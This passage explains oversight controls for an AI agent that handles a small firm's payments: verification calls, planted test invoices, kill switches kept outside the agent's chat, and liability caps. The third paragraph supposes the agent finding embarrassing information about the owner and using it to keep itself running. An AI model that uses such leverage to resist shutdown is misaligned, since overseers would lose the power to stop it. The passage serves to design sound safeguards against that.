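About ten payments a month need a phone call. At five minutes each and $72 an hour, the calls cost $60 a month. If one such payment in 200 is wrong and the average amount is $8,000, the firm would lose an expected $400 a month without the calls. Calls that catch 90% of the errors would save $360 of that. If only one payment in 2,000 were wrong, the calls would save $36, which is less than they cost, and the owner could sensibly require them only for larger amounts.

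Once a month, the accountant plants an invoice with the bank details changed to those of an account the firm owns. Twelve tests a year are too few to measure how well the bookkeeper checks invoices, but they give her a reason to expect a bad one. If she misses two in a row, the agent can't prepare payments to new accounts until she and the owner have reviewed the recent ones. Her pay doesn't depend on the tests or on how many invoices she clears, and she can report her own mistakes without punishment.

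In an emergency, the owner or the accountant can cancel the agent's logins at the bank and the email provider. They do this outside the agent's chat and practise both steps every few months, because Yue may have had a working stop command without knowing it. The accountant uses an account that the agent can't read, so if the agent found something embarrassing about the owner, it could not use that information to keep itself running.

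The last column of the table is the hardest to put into practice. Software companies usually limit their liability to customers, and a firm with eight employees has little power to negotiate. Insurance might cover some of the losses that the table assigns to the builder. If it doesn't, those losses stay with the firm, so the owner should set the bank's cap at an amount the business can afford to lose.
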